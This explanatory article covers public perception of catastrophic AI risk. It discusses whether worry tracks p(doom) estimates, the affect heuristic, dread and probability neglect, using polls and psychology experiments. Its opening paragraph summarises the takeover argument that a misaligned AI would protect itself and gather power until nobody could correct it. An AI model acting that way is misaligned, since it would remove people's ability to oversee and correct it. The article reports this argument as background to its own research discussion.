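# Public perception of catastrophic AI risk: how worry relates to estimated probability

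## What it means for concern to track a probability

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the subset that would end humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. People who take these risks seriously argue that AI systems may surpass humans at science, planning and persuasion. They argue that if such a system's goals differed from human ones, it would have reasons to protect itself and gather power until nobody could correct it. Even a system with no goals of its own could give a small group the means to kill vast numbers of people, for instance by helping them design a disease.

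People's estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom), differ enormously. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that estimates among prominent researchers range from effectively zero for Yann LeCun to 99% for Roman Yampolskiy.

Concern tracks a probability estimate when it rises and falls with that estimate. People who consider an AI catastrophe more likely would then be more worried than people who consider it less likely, and anyone who raised their estimate would become more worried. Neither has to happen. Someone can read a persuasive argument, raise their estimate from 5% to 20%, and sleep as well as before. Someone else can watch a film about a machine takeover and lie awake for a week without thinking a takeover any more or less likely. Whether concern tracks the estimate depends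 a good deal on how concern is defined and on which people and dates are compared.

### Estimate, worry, priority, action

Polls and public debate run together four things that a careful questionnaire would keep apart.

| What the question measures | The question in general form |
|---|---|
| Probability estimate | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI causes this catastrophe by this year?" |
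| Worry | "How worried are you about this catastrophe?" or "How often have you worried about it in the past week?" |
| Stated priority | "Do you agree that reducing this risk should be a priority alongside these other risks?" |
| Action | "What have you done about this risk, or how much would you pay to reduce it?" |

A probability estimate is the number, or the verbal equivalent, that a person gives for how likely the catastrophe is. Small additions to the question can change what the number means. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also told people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded, which makes the answer a conditional probability. A person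 who expects governments to step in could honestly answer 60% to this question and 10% without the assumption, and her worry would probably follow the 10%, if it follows either.

Worry is recurring unease about a risk, as distinct from the belief that the risk is likely. In *Worry*, McCaul and Goetz (2020) explain that psychologists usually define it as a chain of thoughts and images that is unpleasant and hard to control. They distinguish it from fear, which is more intense but briefer. They add that worry has both a frequency and an intensity, and that researchers haven't settled whether to add the two together. This matters more for AI than it might for cancer, because a person could worry intensely about AI on the two days a year when the subject comes up and never think of it otherwise.

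Stated priority is a judgement about what society ought to attend to. The usual wording comes from a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can agree with this without feeling much worry. They can also agree while thinking extinction unlikely, since even a 1% chance might be enough to make it a priority. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that asked US adults about the statement in June 2023, warned that agreement may not translate into support for any particular policy.

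Asking people for a probability estimate may be the wrong way to predict what they will do. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities of loss. When those probabilities were ambiguous, worry affected how much people would pay for cover much more than subjective probability did. The psychologist Marie Helweg-Larsen and her team at Dickinson College similarly found that worry about COVID-19 predicted mask-wearing and distancing better than people's sense of their own risk did.

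When polls ask how concerned people are, the answers mix belief, feeling and priority. "Very concerned" might mean "I think it is likely", "it frightens me" or "the government should do something". Researchers also switch between these senses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, reports in one sentence the share of Americans who "believed" that advanced AI could do harm (34%) and the share "fearing" a catastrophe (12%). A reader cannot tell whether the 12% were afraid or merely expected a bad outcome. Field's survey of AI experts included a similarly ambiguous statement, that artificial general intelligence (defined there as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. An expert could reject it because she thinks the technology is close, or because she thinks distant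 dangers deserve worry too.

Evidence from other hazards is mixed on how closely worry follows estimated risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between the two, even when he matched the worry question to the same hazard as the risk rating. McCaul and Goetz give a typical correlation of about 0.30 across many areas of health, which means that differences in perceived risk account for roughly 9% of the variation in worry (0.30 squared). But Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, surveyed 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 non-experts, and concluded that probability judgements largely drove worry, and that worry in turn largely explained how much action people wanted. These findings may differ partly because Baron and colleagues looked at each person's average desire for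 action over many risks, and averages are less noisy than single answers.

AI surveys often omit Sjöberg's precaution of matching hazards across questions. Rethink Priorities gave the same 2,407 people an estimate question, a worry question and the priority statement, which is rare and useful. But the estimate question was about human extinction by 2100, while the worry question was about the negative effects of AI in general, which many respondents may have taken to mean lost jobs or fraud. Most respondents agreed with the statement and most worried "only a little bit" or less, but this doesn't show that they were calm about extinction specifically.

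### Expected harm, and why worry need not be proportional to it

The simplest benchmark for how much a risk matters is expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) says that virtually all theories of choice under risk at the time were built on the idea that people judge how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then combine the two. If severity is measured in deaths and the world's population is 8 billion, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 10% chance is an expected loss of 800 million. A 50% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people is an expected loss of 5 million. Someone whose worry matched expected harm would worry 16 times as much about the 1% chance of extinction as about the pandemic, and their worry about extinction would grow tenfold if its probability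 rose to 10%.

Few people are like this, and it isn't obvious that they should be. Expected harm is a reasonable guide to where a government should spend money, but worry takes up time and attention and has its own uses. McCaul and Goetz describe a diary study in which students wrote down their worries as they occurred. Well over half involved solving a problem, such as how to patch up a quarrel with a friend. If worry is useful for solving problems, then how much a person worries about a risk should depend partly on what she can do about it. An engineer at an AI company who could change how her employer tests its systems has a use for worry that a retired bus driver with the same probability estimate lacks.

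The time frame also matters. Someone aged seventy could reasonably feel very differently about a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 than about a 10% chance by 2100.

There is some evidence that fear responds to more than probability and severity. *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19* draws on research into fear of crime, where the perceived likelihood, consequences and controllability of becoming a victim all predict how afraid people are. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* adds salience, meaning how readily a risk comes to mind without a prompt, and argues that salience alone can raise or lower perceived risk while probability and severity stay the same. Worry can even be almost unrelated to perceived probability. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, worry was strongly associated with the impact that people thought the disease had on individuals (a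 regression coefficient of 0.47), while people who thought infection more probable worried very slightly less (−0.05). The paper attributes this to familiarity with the virus, which dulled the anxiety. But less worried people may equally have taken fewer precautions and correctly judged that they were more likely to catch it, and a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

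Proportionality is therefore too strict a standard for tracking. A weaker one seems fairer: with severity, control and timing held fixed, a higher estimate should go with more worry, by some amount. In symbols, worry is a function *W*(*p*, *S*, *c*, *t*) of probability, severity, control and time, and tracking requires only that *W* rises when *p* rises and the others stay put. Proportional worry, *W* = *k* × *p* × *S* for some constant *k*, is one special case among many. (All this takes the estimate itself at face value, though as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue, a very small probability is suspect when the argument behind it is more likely than that to be wrong.)

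### Across people, within people, between averages

Researchers can test whether concern tracks estimated probability by comparing different people at one time, the same people over time, or population averages. These comparisons can give different results for the same risk and population.

Comparing people with one another is the easiest approach, since it takes only one survey. Rubin, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *The changing nature of worry about COVID-19 among the English public*, pooled 73 surveys from the pandemic and found a strong link of this kind. People who saw more risk to the country were much more likely to be "very" or "extremely" worried (an odds ratio of 3.41, where 1 would mean no link). Such a comparison cannot show whether a person's worry would change if her estimate did. Some people are more prone to worry in general. In a study of student smokers by McCaul and his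 co-workers, worry about smoking-related illness correlated at 0.31 with a general tendency to worry. A habitual worrier might put AI catastrophe at 1% and rate her worry 3 out of 4, while a placid man puts it at 10% and rates his worry 2. If each rating goes up a step when that person's estimate doubles, each person's worry tracks their own estimate perfectly, even though the person with the higher estimate is less worried.

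Following the same people over time avoids this problem because each person serves as their own baseline. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* includes such an analysis, but of perceived risk rather than worry. People thought infection was more likely when the disease was more common in their area than usual. Kestin and Soares also surveyed people before and after the talk, and matched 89 of them. They asked about probability, confidence and priority but not worry, so their data cannot show whether people who became more pessimistic also became more afraid.

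Most data on public opinion about AI are averages from successive samples of different people. These averages help describe a country's mood but are an unreliable guide to how any individual thinks. The following example gives the worry levels of four invented people in two months of the same year, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Person | Estimate, March | Estimate, October | Worry, March | Worry, October |
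|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 5% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 20% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Nobody's worry in the table tracks their estimate of the probability. Ana and Ben read a technical argument that raised their estimates fivefold but did not change their worry. Alarming news frightened Chloe and Dev without changing their estimates. Both changes happened in the same months, perhaps because the same events prompted the argument and the news, so the averages rose together. A pollster who saw only the bottom row would report that the estimate had doubled and that worry had risen with it.

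Each person's worry can also track their probability estimate while both averages stay flat. This happens if two people go from 10% to 20% and become one step more worried, while two others go from 20% to 10% and become one step less worried. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on attitudes to AI analyses one variable at a time across everybody, and so would miss groups of people whose concerns fit together in quite different ways.

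Averages are hard to interpret even when there are plenty of them, as the English COVID-19 data show. The share of people who were very or extremely worried reached 64.7% in April 2020 and climbed again with the second wave of infections, but it barely rose with the third in the winter of 2021–22, despite a very large increase in cases. Rubin and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to the virus, or that vaccination had made each case less dangerous and people had sensibly adjusted. Worry would have stopped tracking the risk under the first explanation but not under the second.

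### From 1% to 10% on a four-point scale

Suppose a woman's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century rises from 1% to 10%. A pollster asks how worried she is and offers the answers "not at all" (1), "a little" (2), "a fair amount" (3) and "a great deal" (4). When her estimate was 1%, she answered "a little". What should she answer now?

Expected harm has risen tenfold, and a proportional rise in worry would take her from 2 to 20, which is above the top of the scale. But the numbers on the scale only rank the answers, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as much worry as a 2. Suppose instead that her worry rises one step with every tenfold increase in probability, so that 0.1% gives a 1, 1% gives a 2, 10% gives a 3 and certainty gives a 4. That range fits the scale exactly, and a move to "a fair amount" tracks the probability perfectly, though the same answer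 might be a gross underreaction under the proportional rule. The scale gives no basis for choosing between the two rules.

If her answer doesn't change, that isn't conclusive either. Suppose her worry runs from 0 to 100, and she switches from "not at all" to "a little" at 10, to "a fair amount" at 30 and to "a great deal" at 60. Her worry could more than double, from 12 to 29, and she would still tick "a little", while a neighbour with the same thresholds whose worry rose from 29 to 31 would tick a new box. This matters less with thousands of respondents, because a small general rise will move some of them past a threshold and raise the average slightly. For one person, a four-point scale can show the direction of a fairly large change if she starts somewhere in the middle.

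Someone who already worries "a great deal" when they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% has no higher answer to give if their estimate rises to 10%. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. The priority question at the Harvard talk came close to one. Before the event began, 73% of the matched audience strongly agreed, so they had no way to register an increase. Analysts sometimes lose further detail when they combine answers. Rubin and colleagues reduced five degrees of worry to two, "extremely" or "very" against everything else, so a person who went from "not at all" to "somewhat" worried counted as unchanged.

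The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied how older Americans answered percent-chance questions over seven waves of a large survey. Answers clustered at multiples of 5 and 10, and about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Suppose the woman rounded her "1%" to the nearest percentage point and her "10%" to the nearest ten. Her true beliefs would be between 0.5% and 1.5% before and between 5% and 15% after, so her "tenfold" change could be anything from about threefold to thirtyfold.

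Answers of 50% are especially hard to interpret because some people seem to use them to mean "I have no idea", and there is little reason to expect worry to track an answer of that kind. Studies disagree about how common these answers are. *What can we learn from the fifties?* concludes that at least 65% of the 50s in one American survey carried no information, while *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, using a different survey, finds that ordinary rounding explains almost all of the 50s on three out of four questions.

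Preset ranges can also distort changes in people's estimates. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, starting with "under 5%" and "5–20%", and used each range's midpoint in their calculations. They would have recorded the woman's tenfold increase, from 1% to 10%, as a fivefold increase, from 2.5% to 12.5%. If her estimate had quadrupled from 1% to 4%, they would have recorded no change.

The form of the answer may matter most. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, warns that readers can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. For very small probabilities, asking the question may change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible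 until somebody asks about them, and then give them too much weight.

When the institute asked a group of college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. The examples may have pulled the answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up. An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. A moderate level of worry about AI would seem rather low for a 2% chance of extinction and far too high for a 1 in 30 million chance.

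## The affect heuristic and dread

A person's worry can match her probability estimate because the same feeling produced both. Psychologists have studied this as the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky and how beneficial something is by how it makes them feel. If people judge AI this way, the most worried survey respondents may well give the highest estimates of catastrophe, but that would not show that the high estimates caused their worry.

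### From image to feeling to judgment

Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define affect as a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. This feeling arises quickly and automatically. They invite readers to notice how fast the word "treasure" brings up a feeling.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain how such feelings could turn into judgments about a technology. Applied to AI, their account has four steps:

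1. The word "AI" brings images to mind, perhaps a chatbot that helped with a difficult letter and a robot from a film.
2. Past experience has tagged each image with some amount of good or bad feeling.
3. The person draws on this pool of tags and gets an overall impression of AI.
4. She bases both answers on the impression. If it is pleasant, she rates the risk as low and the benefit as high. If it is unpleasant, she does the reverse.

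This takes much less effort than weighing pros and cons, which is why Finucane and colleagues call it a heuristic, or mental shortcut.

The main sign that people use the affect heuristic is that the riskier they judge an activity or technology to be, the less beneficial they tend to judge it. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) reported this pattern in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*. People who disliked an activity or technology overall tended to call it dangerous and of little use, while those who liked it tended to say the opposite.

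People have little real-world basis for judging riskier activities to be less beneficial. Finucane and colleagues point out that very beneficial activities may be dangerous or safe, but governments tend to ban dangerous activities that bring no benefit. Among the activities that remain, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all.

Good news on one subject could therefore change beliefs about another. Suppose a woman reads that AI has helped to find a new antibiotic. She has learned almost nothing about whether AI companies can keep control of their systems, but if she relies on the affect heuristic, the news will improve her impression of AI and she will think a catastrophe less likely.

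### Rating hazards against the clock

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people under time pressure have less chance to think and so rely more on feeling, which should strengthen the inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock counted down 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

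The researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit in several ways.

| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | With time limit | Without time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Across the 23 items, using each group's average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, leaving out cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Across 21 items within each student, then averaged | −0.45 | −0.33 |
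| Across students for each item, then averaged | −0.37 | −0.12 |

All four comparisons went the expected way, but the first two differences are small and the third only approached statistical significance. The fourth, which is the most impressive, concerns whether students who saw more risk than their classmates in an item such as pesticides also saw less benefit in it. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was significantly negative for 13 of the 23 items with the time limit, and for two without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the time limit and 0.07 without it.

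This is fair evidence, but the experiment was small and the time pressure was mild. Students without a time limit also answered quickly, and those with one were only about a second faster per rating.

### One-sided information

The second experiment was designed to change people's impressions by giving them information. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and then rated them again. One group read that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low. Each passage covered only risk or only benefit. For example, the high-benefit passage on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity without oil imports and did not mention accidents or waste.

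Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about its benefits.

Many students didn't respond this way. The passages shifted the judgment they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. When they did, the other judgment moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise didn't change. Both judgments therefore moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of cases.

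Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the same three technologies and passages. They tested 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The table gives the average change in the judgment that each passage left out.

| Information in the passage | Judgment left out | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
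|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The first three results support the original finding and the fourth doesn't. People who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits considerably lower, but they didn't rate it as riskier. In the original experiment, the low-benefit passages on nuclear power and food preservatives had also failed to raise judged risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may arouse feelings more effectively than information about benefits, and that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. If AI is similar, advertising its benefits could make people think it is less risky, but reports that it has disappointed its customers would not make them think it is riskier.

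### Feeling or considered verdict

An inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit could also arise without feelings. A careful person asked to rate the risk of nuclear power might instead judge whether it is worth having overall. If she decides that it is, she will rate its risk low and its benefit high. Finucane and colleagues call this a judgment of "net riskiness", and they accept that Alhakami and Slovic's correlations could not exclude it.

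The time-pressure experiment partly answers this objection. Weighing risks against benefits takes thought, so if the correlation came from weighing, a time limit should have weakened it. Instead, the correlation grew stronger, or at least did not weaken. But a student who had made up her mind about alcohol years earlier could have recalled her verdict in a second or two, even under the time limit.

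The experiment with one-sided passages is less helpful than it first appears. Finucane and colleagues argued that a person who was reasoning would not change her rating of benefit after reading only about risk. That is true if she judges the two separately, but someone who answers every question with an overall verdict would change both ratings, as many students did, because a lower risk makes nuclear power better overall. Some inferences from one attribute to the other are also sensible. According to the high-benefit passage, nuclear power already produced a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader could reasonably suppose that a country wouldn't depend so heavily on something very dangerous.

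Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their experiments rules out reasoning as the cause, and Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that their replication doesn't show that feelings are the cause. They suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", so that the two scales partly measure the same thing. Their test of whether mood plays a role was also inconclusive. Among their American participants, the inverse relationship was stronger in people who happened to be in a pleasant mood, whereas an earlier experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues found that a bad mood strengthened it.

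### Fear and anger

A more direct test is to change what people feel and see whether their estimates change. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports such a test on a national sample of 973 Americans in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The researchers prompted some participants to feel afraid about the attacks and others to feel angry. Fear raised people's estimates of the chance of future harm, and anger lowered them.

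This is better evidence that feelings affect estimates than either experiment on risk and benefit. A "net riskiness" verdict can't easily explain it, since participants weren't weighing terrorism's risks against any benefits. It also concerns chances, which are closer to a probability estimate of an AI catastrophe than a seven-point rating of "risk" is. One weakness is that the researchers induced these emotions partly with news reports, which may have given the two groups different information as well as different feelings.

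The simplest version of the affect heuristic does not easily explain this result. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so if people judged risk only by how good or bad they felt, both emotions should have raised their estimates. The usual explanation is that fearful people feel that events are uncertain and out of their control, while angry people feel certain and in control, knowing whom to blame and feeling able to do something about it.

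For this reason, polls about AI could miss a link between emotion and probability estimates. Suppose that one man is frightened because he thinks nobody could stop a superhuman system, and another is furious with AI companies for training their systems on his illustrations. Both tell a pollster that they are "very concerned". If emotions affect estimates of AI risk as they do estimates of terrorism risk, the first man's fear raises his estimate of catastrophe and the second man's anger lowers his. The pollster would see two equally concerned people give very different estimates, and might conclude that their feelings had not affected them.

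### Dread and the unknown

Research on the affect heuristic grew out of earlier attempts to explain why some hazards alarm people more than others. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, contrast two approaches. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce focused on possible outcomes and their probabilities. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied the qualities of each risk, such as whether people take it on voluntarily.

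In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine such qualities. Later work expanded the list, and in one set of questionnaires 175 people rated 90 hazards, from hair dyes and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 qualities. Many of the ratings were correlated. For instance, people who considered a hazard uncontrollable usually considered it potentially catastrophic too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying scales, and found that two scales captured most of the differences between hazards.

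The first factor is dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and likely to be fatal. The second is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, slow to do harm and poorly understood by science.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Low dread** | Bicycles, home swimming pools | Microwave ovens, water fluoridation |
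| **High dread** | Handguns, nuclear war | Nuclear power, radioactive waste |

Nuclear power scored high on both scales and was among the most dreaded hazards. Dread mattered more than the other scale to how risky people considered a hazard, and Efendic and colleagues describe it as a major influence on which risks the public will accept.

Probability is not among the qualities that make up dread. A reactor accident can be extremely unlikely and still score near the top, while a bicycle ride carries a much larger chance of injury and scores near the bottom. A person who ranks hazards by dread will therefore often depart from a ranking by expected deaths. This needn't be a mistake, since people may reasonably object to dangers that others impose on them. (Dread is also different from ignoring the odds once somebody has stated them.)

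Each hazard's position is an average over many people, so these studies can't show whether the people who dread nuclear power most also think an accident is most likely.

Catastrophic AI risk seems to belong in the same corner as nuclear power. Those who warn about it describe a disaster that would be uncontrollable, imposed on everybody and fatal to many, caused by a new technology whose workings even its designers understand poorly. A program that corrects spelling has hardly any of these features. Someone who rated "AI" as a single hazard would have to average the two somehow, and it isn't obvious which would dominate.

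### Ratings of AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) is the most detailed comparison of public and expert ratings. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 things that AI might do or bring about within ten years. They rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

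Brauner and colleagues describe their method as psychometric, but they didn't ask about control, voluntariness or newness, so their results can't place AI on the scales of dread and unknown risk. They did find the inverse correlation between perceived risk and benefit for AI. Members of the public who rated AI as riskier on average also rated it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the experts the correlation was weaker, at −0.30.

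The weaker correlation among experts is consistent with their relying less on a general impression of AI. But some inverse correlation would probably have appeared even if nobody had relied on such an impression. Each person rated 15 random scenarios from a set that ranged from "AI improves our health" to criminals misusing AI, and someone who got more of the grim ones would have rated risk higher and benefit lower for that reason alone. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, the correlation was almost the same for the public (−0.52) and the experts (−0.53), as one would expect when some scenarios really are riskier and less useful than others.

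The ratings of likelihood bear more directly on whether concern tracks probability. Here are the average ratings for five of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Likelihood, public | Risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 68.4 | 90.5 | 77.8 |
| AI determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | 39.8 | 72.0 |
| AI makes political decisions | −17.0 | 62.8 | 4.0 | 54.7 |
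| AI administers justice | −28.7 | 64.6 | −6.2 | 39.5 |
| AI flies and lands aircraft by itself | 25.2 | 37.0 | 44.9 | −13.0 |

The public rated the first four scenarios as almost equally risky, even though they thought criminal misuse very likely and AI judges rather unlikely. Across all 71 scenarios, the experts considered the developments more likely than the public did (25.2 against 12.7) but less risky (19.3 against 34.7). Each expert average in the table comes from only about 25 people, so small differences in those averages mean little.

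Across individuals, average likelihood and average risk were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 for the public and 0.14 for the experts, and the correlation for the experts was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that people's sense of risk has nothing to do with probability, because the question about risk was ambiguous. Some people may have rated how much danger they were in, which should depend on likelihood, and others how bad the development would be if it happened, which shouldn't. Many of the scenarios are also pleasant, and someone who becomes more confident that AI will improve her health has no reason to feel more at risk.

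*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the same German public, has a similar problem. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences between scenarios in overall value, and likelihood had no significant relation to value. But participants were told to assume that the development had come true when they rated its value, so they were right to disregard its likelihood, and the result doesn't show that people disregard probability in general.

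Only a handful of the 71 scenarios are catastrophic. The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did, though the experts rated the scenarios as more likely overall. Most of the other scenarios concern ordinary uses such as teaching, medical diagnosis, loans and elderly care. This focus is typical of the field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed 251 studies and found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical ones.

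A better test would be whether people who thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity also felt more at risk from that scenario. Each person saw 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 230 members of the German public should have rated this one. Brauner and colleagues report correlations that pool all the scenarios, but their data are public, so somebody could calculate the correlation for this scenario alone.

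## Probability neglect

When people rely on the affect heuristic, their feelings shape their probability estimates. In probability neglect, people react to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. This can happen even when their probability estimates are sound.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when intense emotions are involved, people tend to focus on the bad outcome and not on its likelihood. Large differences in probability often still affect what people do, he wrote, but much less than standard theories of choice predict. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he argued that probability neglect helps explain why people are often far more concerned about terrorist attacks than about statistically larger risks in ordinary life.

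If people neglect probability when they think about AI, changes in someone's p(doom) may be only very weakly related to changes in her worry.

### Treating 1% as 99%, or as zero

Neglecting probability can make people overreact or underreact. Some people treat a small chance of disaster almost as if it were certain. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may put nearly the same value on eliminating two risks of the same dreadful outcome, even if one is at least 20 times as likely as the other.

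Other people treat a small chance as if it were zero. Sunstein describes a study in which people were told that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1%.

Sunstein suggests that people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" without asking how likely harm is. Research on insurance fits this. People will pay little or nothing for cover when the probability of a loss is below some threshold, but much more than the loss they can expect on average when the probability is higher. Sunstein (2007), in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, calls the two reactions "panic and utter neglect".

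The same person can ignore a risk at one time and be alarmed by it at another. Suppose a woman has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% for years and never thinks about it. She then watches a documentary and spends a month convinced that she shouldn't bother saving for retirement. She would give a pollster the same 2% estimate in either period.

The two reactions can also cancel out in a survey. If half the people who estimate the probability at 2% are terrified and the other half are indifferent, their average worry will be moderate. A pollster could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were responding sensibly to a small risk.

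Sunstein thinks it may be sensible for an individual to treat a risk of 1 in 500,000 as zero, but not for a regulator whose decisions affect 200 million people, since about 400 of them would be harmed. With extinction, everyone faces the same event, so a 1 in 500,000 chance would not produce a small group of victims who make the risk visible. The expected loss would still be 16,000 lives in a world of 8 billion people.

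Even when they aren't afraid, people are poor at distinguishing small probabilities. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, the average amount people would pay for insurance did not vary between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of these risks, and it is hard to judge whether 1 in a million is large or small without something to compare it with. But even when people in another study compared two reductions in the risk of a serious injury, they offered only 20% more for the one that was three times as large.

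These results concern probabilities far below most people's estimates of AI risk. Someone who can't tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million may still easily see that 20% is much more than 1%. For AI, it matters more whether frightening outcomes make people insensitive even to differences that large.

### Paying to avoid a shock

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested this by comparing an outcome that arouses strong feelings with one that doesn't. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. Each participant read one probability (1%, 99% or 100%) and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median answers that Sunstein reports.

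| Possible outcome | Median payment at 1% | Median payment at 99% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18-fold |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4-fold |

People would pay less to avoid the shock than the penalty when the bad outcome was almost certain, but seven times as much to avoid the shock as the penalty when it was very unlikely. They can't simply have thought the shock was worse, since they would then have paid more to avoid it at both probabilities.

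Sunstein takes the shock payments as a simple demonstration of neglect, but they may partly reflect the difficulty of pricing a shock. With a $20 penalty, a participant can work out that avoiding a 99% chance of it is worth nearly $20 and that avoiding a 1% chance is worth very little. Someone who has no idea whether avoiding an electric shock is worth $5 or $50 may settle on a figure that sounds reasonable, such as $7 or $10, whatever the probability. Each participant also gave a price for only one probability, so nobody had to notice that avoiding a 99% chance should be worth much more than avoiding a 1% chance.

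Other researchers, including Monat, Averill and Lazarus (1972), have measured people's bodily arousal as they waited for real shocks of differing probability. Sunstein reports that in experiments of this type, where participants waited through a countdown, people reacted more strongly when they expected a more intense shock, but the probability of the shock had no effect. In an experiment by Elliott (1975), people's hearts responded the same way to a 50% chance of a shock as to a certain one.

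Arousal is harder to fake than a hypothetical payment and closer to fear, but it still differs somewhat from worry about AI. A person waiting for a shock knows that it will come within moments or not at all, and preparing her body for it may be sensible even if the chance is only 50%. People may worry about an AI catastrophe on and off for decades, with no countdown to it.

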